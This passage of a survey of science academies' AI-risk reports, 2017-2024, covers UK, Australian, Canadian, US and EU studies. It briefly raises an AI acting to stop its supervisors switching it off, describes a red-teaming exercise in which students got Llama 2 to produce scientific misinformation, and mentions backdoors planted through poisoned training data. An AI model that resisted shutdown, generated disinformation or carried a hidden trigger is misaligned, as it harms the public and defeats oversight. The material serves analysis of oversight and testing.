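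ACOLA published the report in late July 2019 with six key findings. The first, which is the most relevant to severe risks, describes AI as a source of major opportunities and "potentially significant global risks". Its two examples of such risks are mass unemployment caused by technology and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision. Walsh had campaigned publicly against these weapons, which may help explain why they appear. The other five findings are about public trust, regulation, data, skills and the need for an independent body.

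The report mentioned global risks only briefly. It then said that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism were both of limited use, and promised a measured and balanced account. It noted that criminals can misuse any technology and that AI might also help to stop them. It compared some errors by facial recognition systems to the teething problems of a new technology. All of this is reasonable, but it also makes it easy to set aside a severe risk without estimating how likely it is.

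The proposal for an independent body was the report's main institutional idea. The body would bring together people from government, universities and business, and could:

- oversee how organisations design, develop and use AI;
- promote codes of practice and ethical frameworks;
- encourage innovation and help to build up skills;
- take part in international initiatives.

The report compared the proposed body with the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. But its summary did not propose specific legal powers, and said only that the government "could" create the body or give the job to an existing one. The first and third tasks are also in some tension, because a body meant to promote AI may be reluctant to stop a company from using it.

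In the article *Let's be smart about artificial intelligence* (2019), the Australian engineering academy ATSE suggested it could lead a national framework with five actions: public education, advice for organisations that buy AI, better regulation through existing institutions, design requirements that take social effects into account, and investment in research and skills.

The Australian report therefore went further than the Royal Society, which had argued against any overall governance of machine learning. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the Australian report also said that existing law on human rights, privacy and data security could deal with much of the use of AI, and called for changes only where necessary.

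New Zealand's academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, was a partner in the Australian series and also published its own report on AI in 2019. Much of the report by Walsh and colleagues addresses both countries. Walsh and colleagues suggested that Australia and New Zealand would be ideal places to test AI because they have strong legal protection for data and educated workforces. They also warned that if the two countries did not invest in their own expertise, decisions made abroad could shape their societies. They raised concerns about Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves. This principle matters in both countries but does not appear in the Royal Society's recommendations.

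### How the judgments have held up

The British and Australian reports both describe AI as a useful tool that can be unfair, hard to understand and disruptive to employment. On this view, people will reject the tool if they don't trust it, so governments should deal with its faults partly to secure its benefits. The science academies of the G7 countries also issued a statement on AI in 2019.

The warnings about bias and black boxes still apply. The problem with pneumonia patients could arise in a hospital today, and publishing a model's code still does not explain its answers. The first *International AI Safety Report* also covered bias and privacy in 2025. The Royal Society's doubts about testing have become more relevant, because people now use AI models for many purposes that the developers never tested.

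The employment forecasts are harder to assess because several of the figures the Royal Society quoted refer to the 2030s or to "coming decades" and could still turn out to be right or wrong. The Society sensibly declined to choose between them.

The assumption that AI would remain narrow lasted only a few years. In June 2017, two months after the Royal Society report, researchers at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. A single model can now translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a legal document, the kind of transfer between tasks that the Society had described as difficult for computers. The change came within the five to ten years the Society was considering, so it is fair to say the report missed it, though very few people predicted it in 2017.

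The move to general-purpose models also weakened the argument for leaving regulation to each sector. If a hospital and a bank use the same model, the medical regulator can check how the hospital uses it, and the financial regulator can do the same for the bank. But neither is responsible for the model itself, or for what a criminal might do with it. The Royal Society's argument still works for narrow systems such as spam filters and delivery route planners, which remain very common, but it works less well for frontier AI.

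The Australian report was right that criminal misuse is not unique to AI and that AI can also help defenders, a point cybersecurity experts were still making in 2026. But its summary leaves out how much AI might increase the number of people able to do serious harm. This was easier to overlook in 2019, when a sophisticated cyberattack still required a skilled attacker.

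## 2020–2023: US studies of trustworthy AI, human-AI teams and the testing of military AI

The early British and Australian reports dealt with AI across the whole economy. In the US, much of the National Academies' work on AI over the next few years answered narrower questions from federal agencies. Two of the main consensus studies were for the Air Force, one on how people and AI can work together in military operations and the other on how to test aircraft, weapons and other systems that contain AI.

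### Why the military asked

By April 2021 the US Defense Department had nearly 700 AI projects, not counting classified ones. The Army had 232 and the Air Force 80, most of them still in research and development. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, and appear in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). In March 2021, a commission on AI and national security warned that traditional testing was a poor way to find out whether AI would work as intended.

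The Air Force's research laboratory funded the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) because it was worried that too little research existed to guide the design of systems that people and AI would operate together. The Air Force set three tasks for the testing study: compare its own test methods with industry's, consider how AI systems can fail in operation or under cyberattack, and recommend research that would help detect and reduce such failures.

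Both studies were about how to make AI work in military operations, not whether the Air Force should use it. The testing committee expanded its task to cover how the Air Force buys AI, because it found that it could not deal with testing separately. But the National Academies excluded artificial general intelligence from the study. This term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.

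### Two projects for civilian agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, sponsored a workshop on 3 and 4 March 2021 to help turn general principles about trustworthy AI into engineering requirements. The National Academies published the proceedings in May as *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021). Katherine Heller, of Duke University and Google, described AI models that recognised serious skin lesions partly by surgical scars, because the training pictures showed patients who had already had surgery. Such a model could easily miss a lesion in someone who still needs surgery. Ilya Mironov of Facebook described attacks that extracted names and addresses from the training data of GPT-2, an early language model. At the end of the workshop, members of the planning committee, speaking for themselves, picked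 out four themes: broader ways of measuring trustworthiness, independent oversight, continued measurement after release, and designs that allow for failure.

The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (May 2022), a consensus study funded by the National Science Foundation, covered computing research in general, including ethical problems such as the loss of privacy and the spread of false information. The committee concluded that many of these problems arise when people misinterpret research results or use them in unintended ways, and that researchers have a duty to make both less likely. It addressed its recommendations to companies as well as to the National Science Foundation and other federal funders, because ideas and researchers move between companies and universities. The duty to limit misuse would apply to a laboratory deciding whether to publish a powerful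 AI model, but it is too general to settle that decision.

### People and AI as a team

The Air Force laboratory wanted the study of human-AI teams done quickly, so the National Academies gave it an accelerated nine-month schedule, starting in May 2021. Mica Endsley, an engineer whose 1988 definition of situation awareness is a standard one in the field, chaired the 11-member committee. Most of the evidence came from 40 years of research on how people work with automated systems, such as those in aircraft. The committee argued that the difficulties found in that research would also arise with AI, which is plausible, but it had much less direct evidence about people working with AI.

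The committee recommended thinking of a person and an AI system as a team in which the person should generally have authority, for ethical and practical reasons. It judged that such a team would do better than a person or an AI system alone only if people could predict what the AI system would do, trust it to the right degree, make good decisions with its help, and control it in time.

Suppose that Captain Ruiz supervises a program that plans cargo flights. The program chooses the routes, airfields and fuel loads, and she can change or reject any plan. To do this well, she needs **situation awareness**, which has three levels in Endsley's definition:

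- She has to perceive what is happening. For example, she notices that one airfield has stopped sending weather reports.
- She has to understand what it means. Two aircraft are on their way to that airfield, and nobody knows whether they can land.
- She has to project what will happen next. In 40 minutes the aircraft will have too little fuel to reach another airfield.

Ruiz also needs **transparency**, which means being able to see what the planner is doing and what information it is using. If her screen shows that the planner's latest weather report for the airfield is six hours old, she can see why it still rates the airfield as safe. A screen showing every calculation behind the plan would be less useful, because she wouldn't have time to read it. The National Academies therefore called for transparency without information overload.

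**Calibrated trust** means that Ruiz relies on the planner as much as its reliability in the situation justifies. On an ordinary day with fresh data, she can approve its plans after a quick look. When the data are old or the enemy has started to attack airfields, she should check the plans more carefully. Too much trust would lead her to approve a dangerous plan. If she trusts the planner too little, she will redo all its work by hand and the Air Force will gain nothing from it.

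### Why people notice failures late

If the planner works well for months, Ruiz's superiors will probably give her other tasks, since saving her time was one reason for buying it. She will then look at the planner less often and get less practice at planning flights herself. A new colleague who has only ever supervised the planner may never learn to plan flights. When the planner fails, Ruiz will have to notice the problem, work out what has happened and make a new plan quickly, with skills she has barely used for months.

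More automation improves results when the system works but can make failures worse. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that bigger trees fall harder. Endsley has described a related "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its supervisors are to be ready to take over.

In a hypothetical example, the planner makes 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 plans, and Ruiz, who is used to finding errors, catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. Engineers then improve the planner so that it makes only ten errors in 100,000 plans. Ruiz now sees errors so rarely that she catches just two, and eight get through. The better planner is still safer overall, but human supervision contributes much less to that safety. Anyone who assumed that Ruiz would still catch 80% of the errors would expect only two to get through.

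The planner can mislead Ruiz even when she is paying attention. The committee cited studies in which people who received a wrong recommendation from an automated system became more likely to make the same mistake, so a human check on an AI system is less independent than it looks.

The National Academies pointed out that transparency helps only after something has drawn the person's attention to the system, so better transparency does not fully solve the problem. Ruiz would need an alert that the weather data are out of date, not just a screen where she could find this out. But a planner can give such an alert only if its designers have thought of the problem or it can recognise that the situation is unusual.

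The committee thought AI would be most useful, and least likely to leave people unprepared, if it helped them understand large amounts of information. An AI system that does a whole job, from collecting data to taking action, leaves its supervisor the least prepared. Research has found that having people occasionally do the task by hand can keep them more engaged and help them retain their skills, although it gives up some of the time that automation saves.

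Some AI systems, for example in cyber defence, act too fast for anyone to check each action. The committee discussed **on-the-loop** control for these cases. In its account, nobody expects the supervisor to prevent an error, but she may be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. This is much weaker oversight than most people would imagine if the Air Force told them a human was supervising its AI.

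### The 57 research objectives

The committee set out 57 objectives for research. They cover:

- models and measures of how well human-AI teams perform;
- ways for people and AI to communicate and coordinate their work;
- situation awareness, including protection against enemies who feed false information into a system;
- explanations that people can use in the time they have;
- methods of handing tasks back and forth between people and AI;
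- how trust changes over time and spreads through larger teams;
- how human and AI biases combine;
- training for people who work with AI;
- better ways to design and test the systems.

The committee sorted the 57 objectives into those for the next one to five years, six to ten years and 11 to 15 years. It gave priority to the most basic and achievable work but considered all the objectives important and could not fully rank them. The list is therefore less useful to a laboratory that cannot pursue them all.

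The National Academies call the objectives "fundamental prerequisites to the safe introduction of AI into critical operations". Taken literally, this and the timetable imply that the Air Force should not use AI in such operations until the later 2030s. The committee did not draw that conclusion, and expected that the military might well begin to adopt AI for limited purposes in the foreseeable future.

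### Testing AI in the Air Force

The testing study took more than a year, according to Federal News Network. It started from the Air Force's existing test system, which had worked well since the 1950s and has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a new aircraft or weapon meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, people like its eventual users try to carry out missions with it in realistic conditions. If the aircraft or weapon fails, it goes back to the engineers.

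This method works best when the Air Force can write down in advance what a system must do. It can require a missile to fly 100 kilometres, for example, and measure whether it does. It could also require a machine-learning program to find 95% of the trucks in drone video, but the result would depend on the videos in the test. A program that passes on desert footage may fail in snow, or when the enemy covers the trucks with branches. Nobody can list every scene the program will encounter, and engineers can't inspect its rules one by one, because it learned them from examples.

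The National Academies considered it certain that AI models in service would encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave unexpectedly. Engineers then have to collect data on the new conditions, retrain the model and test it under both old and new conditions. The original test results are weak evidence of how the retrained model will perform. Developmental and operational testing are also no longer clearly separate, because development continues after the system enters service.

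Adding the model to a larger system creates further problems. A model that finds trucks accurately on its own may work badly with a real drone's camera, or mislead the person who reads its results. Enemies may also tamper with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. Even the best test methods might not detect some of these attacks before then.

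The National Academies explain in a chapter of the report that most current AI models do not learn by themselves in the field, and that many would give the same answer every time if they received exactly the same data. Their behaviour is hard to predict mainly because real data vary and even small changes can cause strange failures. This account is more accurate than the committee's summary, which gives the impression that models constantly learn and change while in use. Since most models do not change on their own, the Air Force can at least decide when to change them and test each new version first.

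The committee's main recommendations were that the Air Force should:

- appoint a general or senior civilian official as "champion" for AI testing, with the authority and money to make changes across the service;
- test AI throughout its life, with designers, testers and users working together;
- set up red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and use their findings in later tests;
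- collect better data and invest in simulators;
- train staff at all levels and measure how well people work with AI systems.

The committee also agreed with Pentagon testing officials that any substantial update to AI in a mission-critical or safety-critical system should go through operational testing before use. The test could take place in a realistic simulation to save time. This is probably the most useful safeguard in the study, because it deals directly with changes to a model after it has passed its test. The National Academies later examined safety engineering for machine learning outside the military.

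Most of the recommendations named someone who could act on them, and the idea of a champion had a good precedent. In 2015 another National Academies committee had recommended putting one person in charge of experimentation in the Air Force, and the service's chief of staff did so. The 2023 committee's central question was how much testing is enough, and it concluded that the answer depends on the system's use, the urgency and the risks. That is fair, but it leaves a lot of discretion to a commander who is under pressure to deploy a system.

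The committee was concerned that the Air Force would fail to adopt AI successfully, and wrote that there was "no time to waste". It noted that language models tend to produce nonsense or statements inconsistent with the information they receive. It had no method for measuring how much this would matter in the models' various uses, and the National Academies recorded that gap as a finding.

### Was AI inadequate "for the foreseeable future"?

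The committee on human-AI teams predicted in its summary that AI would remain inadequate on its own in "many complex and novel situations" for the foreseeable future. This prediction can now be at least partly checked. The wording in the introduction is stronger, with "most novel situations" in place of "many". Later in the same chapter, the National Academies describe AI systems, without qualification, as incapable of performing adequately in novel situations.

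The mildest version of the prediction still looks right in 2026. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several US cities, but the companies choose where the cars operate and employ people who can help remotely when a car runs into difficulty. AI had also beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights before the committee met, though a duel between two aircraft has fixed rules and is much simpler than a war. The prediction is also easy to defend because "many" is vague and "foreseeable" has no date.

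The strongest version of the committee's claim has not held up well. The committee reasoned that machine learning only recognises patterns, so it cannot work out the effects of possible actions or reflect on past ones. Within a few years of the report, which planned research for the next 15, AI agents were writing computer programs that were new to them, running them, finding out why they failed and trying something else. Researchers still disagree about whether this involves a real understanding of cause and effect, but it is adequate performance in at least some novel situations.

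The committee also argued that people need to supervise AI, for two reasons. The first was that people must handle the situations AI cannot, an argument that becomes weaker as AI improves. The second was that military ethics and Defense Department directives require people to direct AI systems, and that service members remain responsible for what happens in a mission. If Captain Ruiz's AI planner sends an aircraft to an airfield under attack, the Air Force will want a person to answer for the decision, however capable the planner is.

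The committee's evidence shows that people can be poor at supervising AI systems even when supervision is needed. More capable systems may be harder to supervise, because people pay less attention to systems that rarely fail. The committee had in mind systems that fail by accident, such as a planner using old weather data. On-the-loop control works only if the supervisor can still switch the system off, and the committee did not examine what would happen if an AI system acted to prevent this.

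## 2022–2026: academies in Canada, Australia and the UK before and after ChatGPT

While the US committees studied military AI, academies in Canada, Australia and the UK looked at civilian uses, especially in scientific research. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that people could use without training, in November 2022. The Canadian report came out six months before the release, the Australian academies delivered theirs about four months after it, and the Royal Society published its main report in May 2024.

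### Canada: AI as a research tool

The Council of Canadian Academies' *Leaps and Boundaries* (2022) is about AI in science and engineering. The National Research Council of Canada requested the study, with support from four research funders. They wanted to know what legal, ethical, social and policy challenges would arise if Canadian researchers used AI to design their work and make discoveries.

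Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, chaired the panel of nine, which met online five times in 2021 and 2022. Its members included a computer scientist, a philosopher of science and a management consultant. Seven outside reviewers commented on a draft, and the council released the report on 10 May 2022.

At the time, researchers mostly used AI to analyse data, for example to track insect biodiversity or predict protein structures. The panel expected AI to move into earlier stages of research, such as suggesting hypotheses and designing experiments. It thought AI systems might eventually carry out every stage on their own, but considered this "far from the present-day capabilities of AI systems".

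The panel was concerned about whether scientists could trust results from AI. Many researchers did not share their code and data, so nobody else could repeat the work. Models trained on biased data could give wrong answers. Black-box models were a problem even when accurate, because science is supposed to explain things as well as predict them. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a new alloy will resist rust, but nobody knows why. Engineers can still use the alloy, but scientists have learned very little about rust and cannot tell when the model's next prediction will be wrong.

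The panel also considered how AI might affect research funding. If AI becomes the standard way to do a task, funders may expect every applicant to use it, and a small university that can't pay for the computing power could lose grants to a richer one. The panel warned that a few organisations might monopolise scientific knowledge. Funders might also use AI to help judge applications. The panel thought this could either reduce or worsen the disadvantages some groups already faced, and wanted careful testing first.

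Canada had no single law on AI, and the federal and provincial governments share the power to make one. The laws that had begun to deal with AI mostly covered personal data, so a model that designs batteries might fall outside them. The law was also unclear about who would own an AI system's inventions and who would be liable if its predictions caused harm. The panel concluded that the technology was developing faster than the law.

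These concerns are still relevant, but the panel was mostly thinking of specialised tools that researchers would need the right data and skills to use. The report's glossary defines deep learning, black boxes and an "AI scientist", but has no entry for language models, which were already several years old. By the end of 2022, a student with no programming skills could ask a chatbot to summarise a paper, write code or draft a grant application. This made AI much easier to use than the panel had expected, but also made researchers more dependent on the few companies that ran the chatbots. It is hard to blame the panel, since very few people predicted how quickly the public would take up chatbots.

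The panel predicted the direction of research more accurately. The Council of Canadian Academies wrote in its online summary that AI would develop hypotheses and experiments "in the near future" with minimal human involvement. AI agents can now do this for some kinds of research, although people still choose most of the questions.

None of the panel's seven headline findings is about loss of control or the deliberate misuse of AI, although one mentions cybersecurity. The panel cited drug discovery as a field that AI was already changing, but people could also use software that searches for medicines to find poisons. The study's scope does not fully explain why the headline findings omit misuse, since the sponsors' question could have covered it as an ethical and policy problem.

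Tijs Creutzberg, who directed the council's assessments in 2022, later became its president. He was a witness in a Canadian parliamentary committee's study of AI, according to openparliament.ca. Such testimony is a quick way to update old advice, although it does not require a panel's agreement.

### Australia: an answer in weeks

In February 2023 Ed Husic, Australia's Minister for Industry and Science, asked for advice on generative AI. The National Science and Technology Council commissioned a report from the Australian academies, which delivered it in March, according to the Chief Scientist's *Rapid Response Information Report* (2023). The work therefore took less than nine weeks.

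The report was meant to answer two questions:

- What are the opportunities and risks of large language models, and of general-purpose models that also handle images or sound, over the next two, five and ten years?
- What have other advanced economies done about the opportunities and effects of AI since the launch of models like ChatGPT?

*Generative AI*, by Bell, Thomas and colleagues, was produced quickly even though many people worked on it. It had four lead authors, 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers, the same number of outside reviewers as the much slower Canadian study. All four lead authors were fellows of the Australian humanities or engineering academy, and Genevieve Bell was a fellow of both. This probably saved time, because the academies could turn to people they already knew.

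The narrow questions probably helped more. The academies' 2019 report covered AI across the whole economy and proposed an independent body to oversee it. In 2023 the minister asked for examples of what other countries were doing, rather than what Australia should do. Experts can collect examples much faster than they can agree on a recommendation.

*Generative AI* (2023), the summary from the engineering academy ATSE, raises four issues about risk: the dangers and benefits of widespread adoption, the adequacy of national planning and policies, the suitability of existing law, and competition between countries over AI. These are sensible subjects for a government to consider, but the list doesn't show a minister how likely any particular harm is or which one to deal with first.

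The ten-year question was the hardest to answer so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the original ChatGPT, in the same month that the academies delivered the report, so a forecast for 2033 could hardly account for it. The two-year question was more realistic and more useful to a minister who had to make decisions soon.

The academies publicised the report on 1 June 2023, two to three months after they delivered it. ATSE (2023) quotes Richard Holden, the chair of ACOLA's board, who called generative AI "transformational" and said that decision makers needed to understand its risks and opportunities better. He also wanted Australia to engage "proactively and passionately" with the technology, which suggests that he did not think it might cause a catastrophe.

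### The Royal Society before the Bletchley summit

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its main subject was the risks of frontier AI. The government worked with the Royal Society and five other organisations to collect views beforehand, and ministers attended most of the 24 events.

According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks listed on the summit's agenda. They added others that did not depend on the most capable models, such as deepfakes, financial crime, biased decisions and job losses. They disagreed a good deal about how serious the risks were and what AI could do. The government concluded that an assessment of the evidence from around the world would be very useful, and the *International AI Safety Report* later provided one.

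The government's summary is weak evidence of what scientists thought. It includes points that only one person made, and nobody had to support their claims with evidence. The government warned readers not to treat the summary as a consensus.

The Royal Society held its own events on 25 October. Its *Science x AI Safety* (2023) describes an invitation-only workshop with the government's science department, where senior scientists from universities and industry would discuss the risks of AI in their own fields. That evening the Royal Society held a free public discussion of short-, medium- and long-term risks. The notice for it mentioned privacy, research integrity and a possible "existential threat", which usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

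### An exercise with science students

The same day, 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science tried to make a language model produce scientific disinformation. The Society organised this red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI models. The students used Llama 2, which Meta allows people to download. Meta took part and sent an observer, according to Time.

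The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* explains the design. The students were based in and around London. The organisers did not select them for computer skills or train them to get past a model's safeguards, and the students promised to do no harm. Each student played two of these four roles, one in each session:

- a Good Samaritan, who spreads false information by accident while trying to help;
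- a profiteer, who wants to make money, for example by selling an unproven treatment;
- an attention hacker, who enjoys causing disruption or provoking strong reactions;
- a coordinated influence operator, who runs a campaign to advance an agenda.

Nine academics advised on the challenges, which became harder as each session went on. Staff from the two organisations then graded the model's responses using a simple scoring guide.

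In two hours the students submitted more than 260 responses, and most contained apparent misinformation. One was an advertisement for an imaginary clean fuel, with made-up statistics. Others included abstracts of scientific articles that did not exist. Llama 2's safeguards generally blocked well-known falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change, as well as discriminatory text. The safeguards worked less well on specialist subjects, where the students' knowledge gave them an advantage over most of the public.

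The model also gave false answers to people who were not trying to elicit them. One student asked about long COVID and got the answer that there was no such thing. Another response cast doubt on the scientific consensus that human activity is raising carbon dioxide levels. These errors may matter more than the fake advertisement, because a person who asks an honest question has less reason to check the answer.

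The organisers acknowledged that they had tested only one model, with students from one country, and that the results might be different in a crisis such as a new epidemic. There are other reasons for caution:

- Some of the challenges told students to submit a conversation once the model had produced false or misleading content. Many failed attempts may therefore be missing, so the share of submissions with misinformation is not the model's failure rate.
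- No comparison group did the same tasks without Llama 2. A climate science student can probably invent a convincing falsehood without help, so the exercise can't show how much the model added.
- Staff graded the texts, but the organisers did not measure whether members of the public would believe them.

The Royal Society's *Post-graduate science students break Large Language Model guardrails* (2023), a press release, suggested that the safeguards against common falsehoods could prevent the general public from generating misinformation at scale. This is too optimistic, because anyone can download and modify Llama 2, so a serious propagandist could remove the safeguards. The later note was more cautious and warned that even Good Samaritans had produced misinformation.

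After the exercise, the students felt more able to generate harmful misinformation but less worried about its spread in their own fields, possibly because they had seen the model's mistakes first-hand. One student said people could still spot a language model's output more easily than good human disinformation, but expected this to change soon.

The exercise was an inexpensive, practical test of one kind of misuse, and it showed that scientists can find weaknesses a general tester would probably miss. It had little bearing on catastrophic risk, because the Society could not reasonably have asked students to try to design a virus.

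### What the UK academies said about existential risk

Adrian Smith, a statistician who was then president of the Royal Society, attended the summit. Afterwards, Smith (2023) acknowledged that senior AI researchers, including some of the Society's Fellows, had warned of existential risk. He wanted people to "separate reality from the hype", and thought the hype could distract them from privacy, bias, misinformation and changes to work.

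Politicians do have limited time, so this argument has some force. But Smith did not explain which warnings were hype, or why the Fellows who had given them were wrong. He also gave no evidence that interest in existential risk had reduced attention to other problems. Participants at the government's events before the summit had discussed both.

*A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* is more balanced. The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences issued it after the summit. They called for systems to reduce both the immediate effects of AI and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". This was a change from the Royal Society's 2017 report, which made no recommendation about risks of this kind.

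However, the academies did not explain how AI might cause an existential catastrophe or how to prevent one. They wrote that the longer-term risks were important but that the near-term ones "must be addressed" because they could reduce trust and slow the adoption of useful technology. By calling existential risk "longer-term", the academies also took a position on when it might arise, a major point of disagreement among AI researchers.

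The four academies promised to support comprehensive standards for AI safety and to provide experts to help identify new risks. The second promise is easier to keep, because academies know many experts but cannot enforce standards.

### Science in the age of AI

The Royal Society used what it learned from these events in its next large report, *Science in the age of AI* (May 2024). The report covers how AI is changing research, the opportunities and risks it brings scientists, and how governments, universities, companies and funders can support its use.

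More than 100 scientists contributed to the report, and an expert working group of academics and people from industry led it. According to the Royal Society's *Executive summary*, the evidence included interviews with Fellows, several workshops, a global patent review, a historical review of the literature and a classification of how scientists use AI. This gave the Society a broad picture of scientists' experiences, but interviews are less good at showing how common a problem is, because people who agree to talk about AI may be unusually keen on it or worried about it.

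The Society found that AI was making research harder to **reproduce**, meaning that other scientists often could not repeat a study and get the same result. Suppose Dr Khan uses a company's language model to sort 50,000 patient records by symptom. Another team wants to check her results, but:

- she did not write down all the instructions she gave the model;
- the company has replaced the model with a newer version;
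- the company will not reveal what data it used for training;
- nobody can explain why the model put a particular patient in a particular group.

The other team may get different results and have no way to find out who is right. The Society also worried that funders and universities might reward people for being "good at AI" rather than "good at science". Dr Khan might get a grant more easily with a language model than with an older statistical method, even if the older one suited her question better.

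*Science in the age of AI* (Chowdhury, 2024), a presentation by the Society's head of policy for data and digital technologies, warns that science could completely lose the public's trust if it does not deal with the problem. That seems exaggerated, since science has long had trouble with reproducibility and most people still trust it. But if scientists base new drugs or climate policies on results that nobody can check, the harm could be serious.

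### Dependence on private companies

Many of the problems with reproducibility arise because companies own the models and the computers that run them. The Society found that universities and industry were both producing new AI for science, and that companies such as Alphabet, Siemens, IBM and Samsung appeared to have considerable influence in science and engineering. A university can still train a small model but usually can't afford to train a large one, so its researchers have to rely on what a company chooses to tell them about its model.

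The Royal Society's *Recommendations* include two ways to reduce this dependence. The first is for funders, companies and universities to share computing power and data, perhaps through regional centres similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together. The second is for policymakers to consider requiring companies that lead research to release their training data, methods and benchmarks (standard tests of model performance).

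The second idea would do more for reproducibility, but companies would probably resist it because their data and methods are often what they sell. The Society did not explain how a government could enforce the requirement on a company based in another country.

The other recommendations were to train scientists to use AI properly, make AI tools easier for non-specialists to use, follow open science principles, and build scientists' ability to oversee AI. Much of this resembles what the Canadian panel had written two years earlier about black boxes, missing code and unequal access to computers, though ChatGPT had since made the problems more common and the companies more important.

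### Safety and openness

The Society gave more attention to misuse than the Canadian panel had in its headline findings. It listed biased data, deliberate tampering with data, scientific misinformation and the "malicious repurposing" of AI models among the risks. It recommended that funders and universities:

- pay for work to classify the risks of AI in each field of science, particularly sensitive ones such as chemical and biological research;
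- train scientists to look ahead for risks and test models before release;
- involve AI specialists, other scientists and affected communities in safety checks.

Under these recommendations, a biologist who builds a model that predicts how viruses mutate might ask colleagues to try to misuse it before she publishes it. That would be a sensible precaution, but it would not help with a company's general-purpose model, because a university cannot stop the company from releasing it.

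This advice is also in tension with the Society's support for open science. If a team publishes its model, data and code, other scientists can check the work, but terrorists can also use it. The benefits of openness clearly outweigh the danger for a weather model, but may not for the virus model. The Society recognised the problem and noted the growing use of "gradual" openness, in which developers release a model with safeguards against credible risks. It wrote that more work was needed on how to reduce the dangers, but did not set out a test for deciding which models scientists should keep private.

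*Science in the age of AI* is not a report on frontier AI. The Society noted that prominent computer scientists' warnings about the risks to humanity had turned AI into a mainstream political issue, but it did not assess whether the warnings were right. It explicitly excluded the potential of artificial general intelligence, as the US National Academies had done in their study of Air Force testing. None of the Society's work for the Bletchley summit assessed frontier AI either.

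### The US–UK forum

The Royal Society discussed AI in science again in June 2024, when it held a two-day forum in London with the US National Academy of Sciences. The two academies' *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025) summarises the discussions. Its recommendations are the speakers' own, so it has roughly the same authority as workshop proceedings. Videos of the forum are on the Society's website.

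## 2023–2026: European academies and their advice to EU institutions

While the Royal Society was preparing *Science in the age of AI*, academies across Europe were working on a similar question for the European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law. The Commission had asked them how scientists could make more use of AI. The EU was also finishing its AI Act, a broad law on AI, but the Commission turned to other experts for help with the rules on the most capable models.

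### How the academies advise the Commission

The Commission gets this advice through its Scientific Advice Mechanism. The Commission asks a question and explains in a scoping paper what the answer should cover. SAPEA, the consortium of academy networks, then appoints a working group of experts nominated by academies to review the evidence. The Chief Scientific Advisors use this review to write a separate opinion.

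The experts in the working group are responsible for the evidence review, and the Advisors are responsible for the opinion. Both documents carry a notice that they do not necessarily represent the Commission's views. The academies that nominate the experts do not sign either document, so it would be wrong to cite one as the position of an academy such as the Czech Academy of Sciences.

The EU funds most of SAPEA's work, according to the German engineering academy acatech, and a unit in the Commission's research department helps the Advisors prepare their opinions. The Commission decides what to ask, although the funding and staff support do not prove that it influences the conclusions. Other questions since 2022 have included how the EU could manage crises better and how to help people eat healthy and sustainable food, according to CORDIS.

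### The 2023 question

In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, asked how the Commission could "accelerate a responsible uptake of AI in science" to boost innovation and prosperity, strengthen European science and help solve social problems. Her question was based on the assumption that scientists should adopt AI faster, so the experts could discuss how to do this responsibly but had little room to ask whether faster adoption was a good idea.

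SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) is the evidence review. Its six authors, who included computer scientists and a law professor, worked from October 2023 to January 2024 and held three expert workshops. Because time was short, they did a rapid literature review instead of a systematic one. European Interest's *A new European institute for AI in science* reports that Vestager and Iliana Ivanova, the commissioner for research, received the review and the Advisors' opinion on 15 April 2024.

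The working group left out AI's effects on society in general because the AI Act was intended to deal with them. However, SAPEA noted in the foreword that many problems with AI in research would probably fall outside the Act. Lawmakers had agreed to exempt AI systems used only for research and innovation.

### What SAPEA found about risk

SAPEA thought the main obstacle to using AI in science was the gap in resources between companies and universities. Companies spent an estimated $340 billion on AI in 2021, about 280 times as much as the European Commission. Their models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones. By 2020 almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities were taking jobs in industry, compared with 21% in 2004. Scientists therefore increasingly had to use commercial models they could not inspect.

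The working group graded its findings by the strength of the evidence:

| Grade | Evidence | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Little uncertainty | A large body of evidence and systematic analyses | The leading models lack transparency, and academics depend on the companies that provide them |
| Some uncertainty | Some evidence | AI could contribute to biological weapons, hacking, fraud and misinformation |
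| High uncertainty | Little evidence and no systematic analysis | Having to learn AI skills may put more pressure on academics |

The grades are a good idea because a busy official can see at once which findings are well supported. But the finding on misuse has a single grade for several very different threats, so the official cannot tell which of them have better evidence. Criminals were already using deepfakes in 2024, whereas the evidence that AI would help someone make a biological weapon was still mostly expert judgment.

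In a short passage on biological weapons, SAPEA wrote that AI could inform the creation of deadlier agents and that the possibility of a biological catastrophe required safeguards. On cybersecurity, it noted that some people had reported moderate success using ChatGPT to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It expected AI to get better at this. SAPEA considered it undeniable that military AI might make war more likely, and wanted policymakers to require human involvement throughout the life of every military system.

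The paragraph under the review's heading on "existential harms" covers the carbon footprint of training large models, political instability and AI-enabled weapons. It does not mention loss of control. The working group noted that researchers were debating whether AI was on course for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and thought AGI might still be out of immediate reach.

### From a safety institute to a monitoring node

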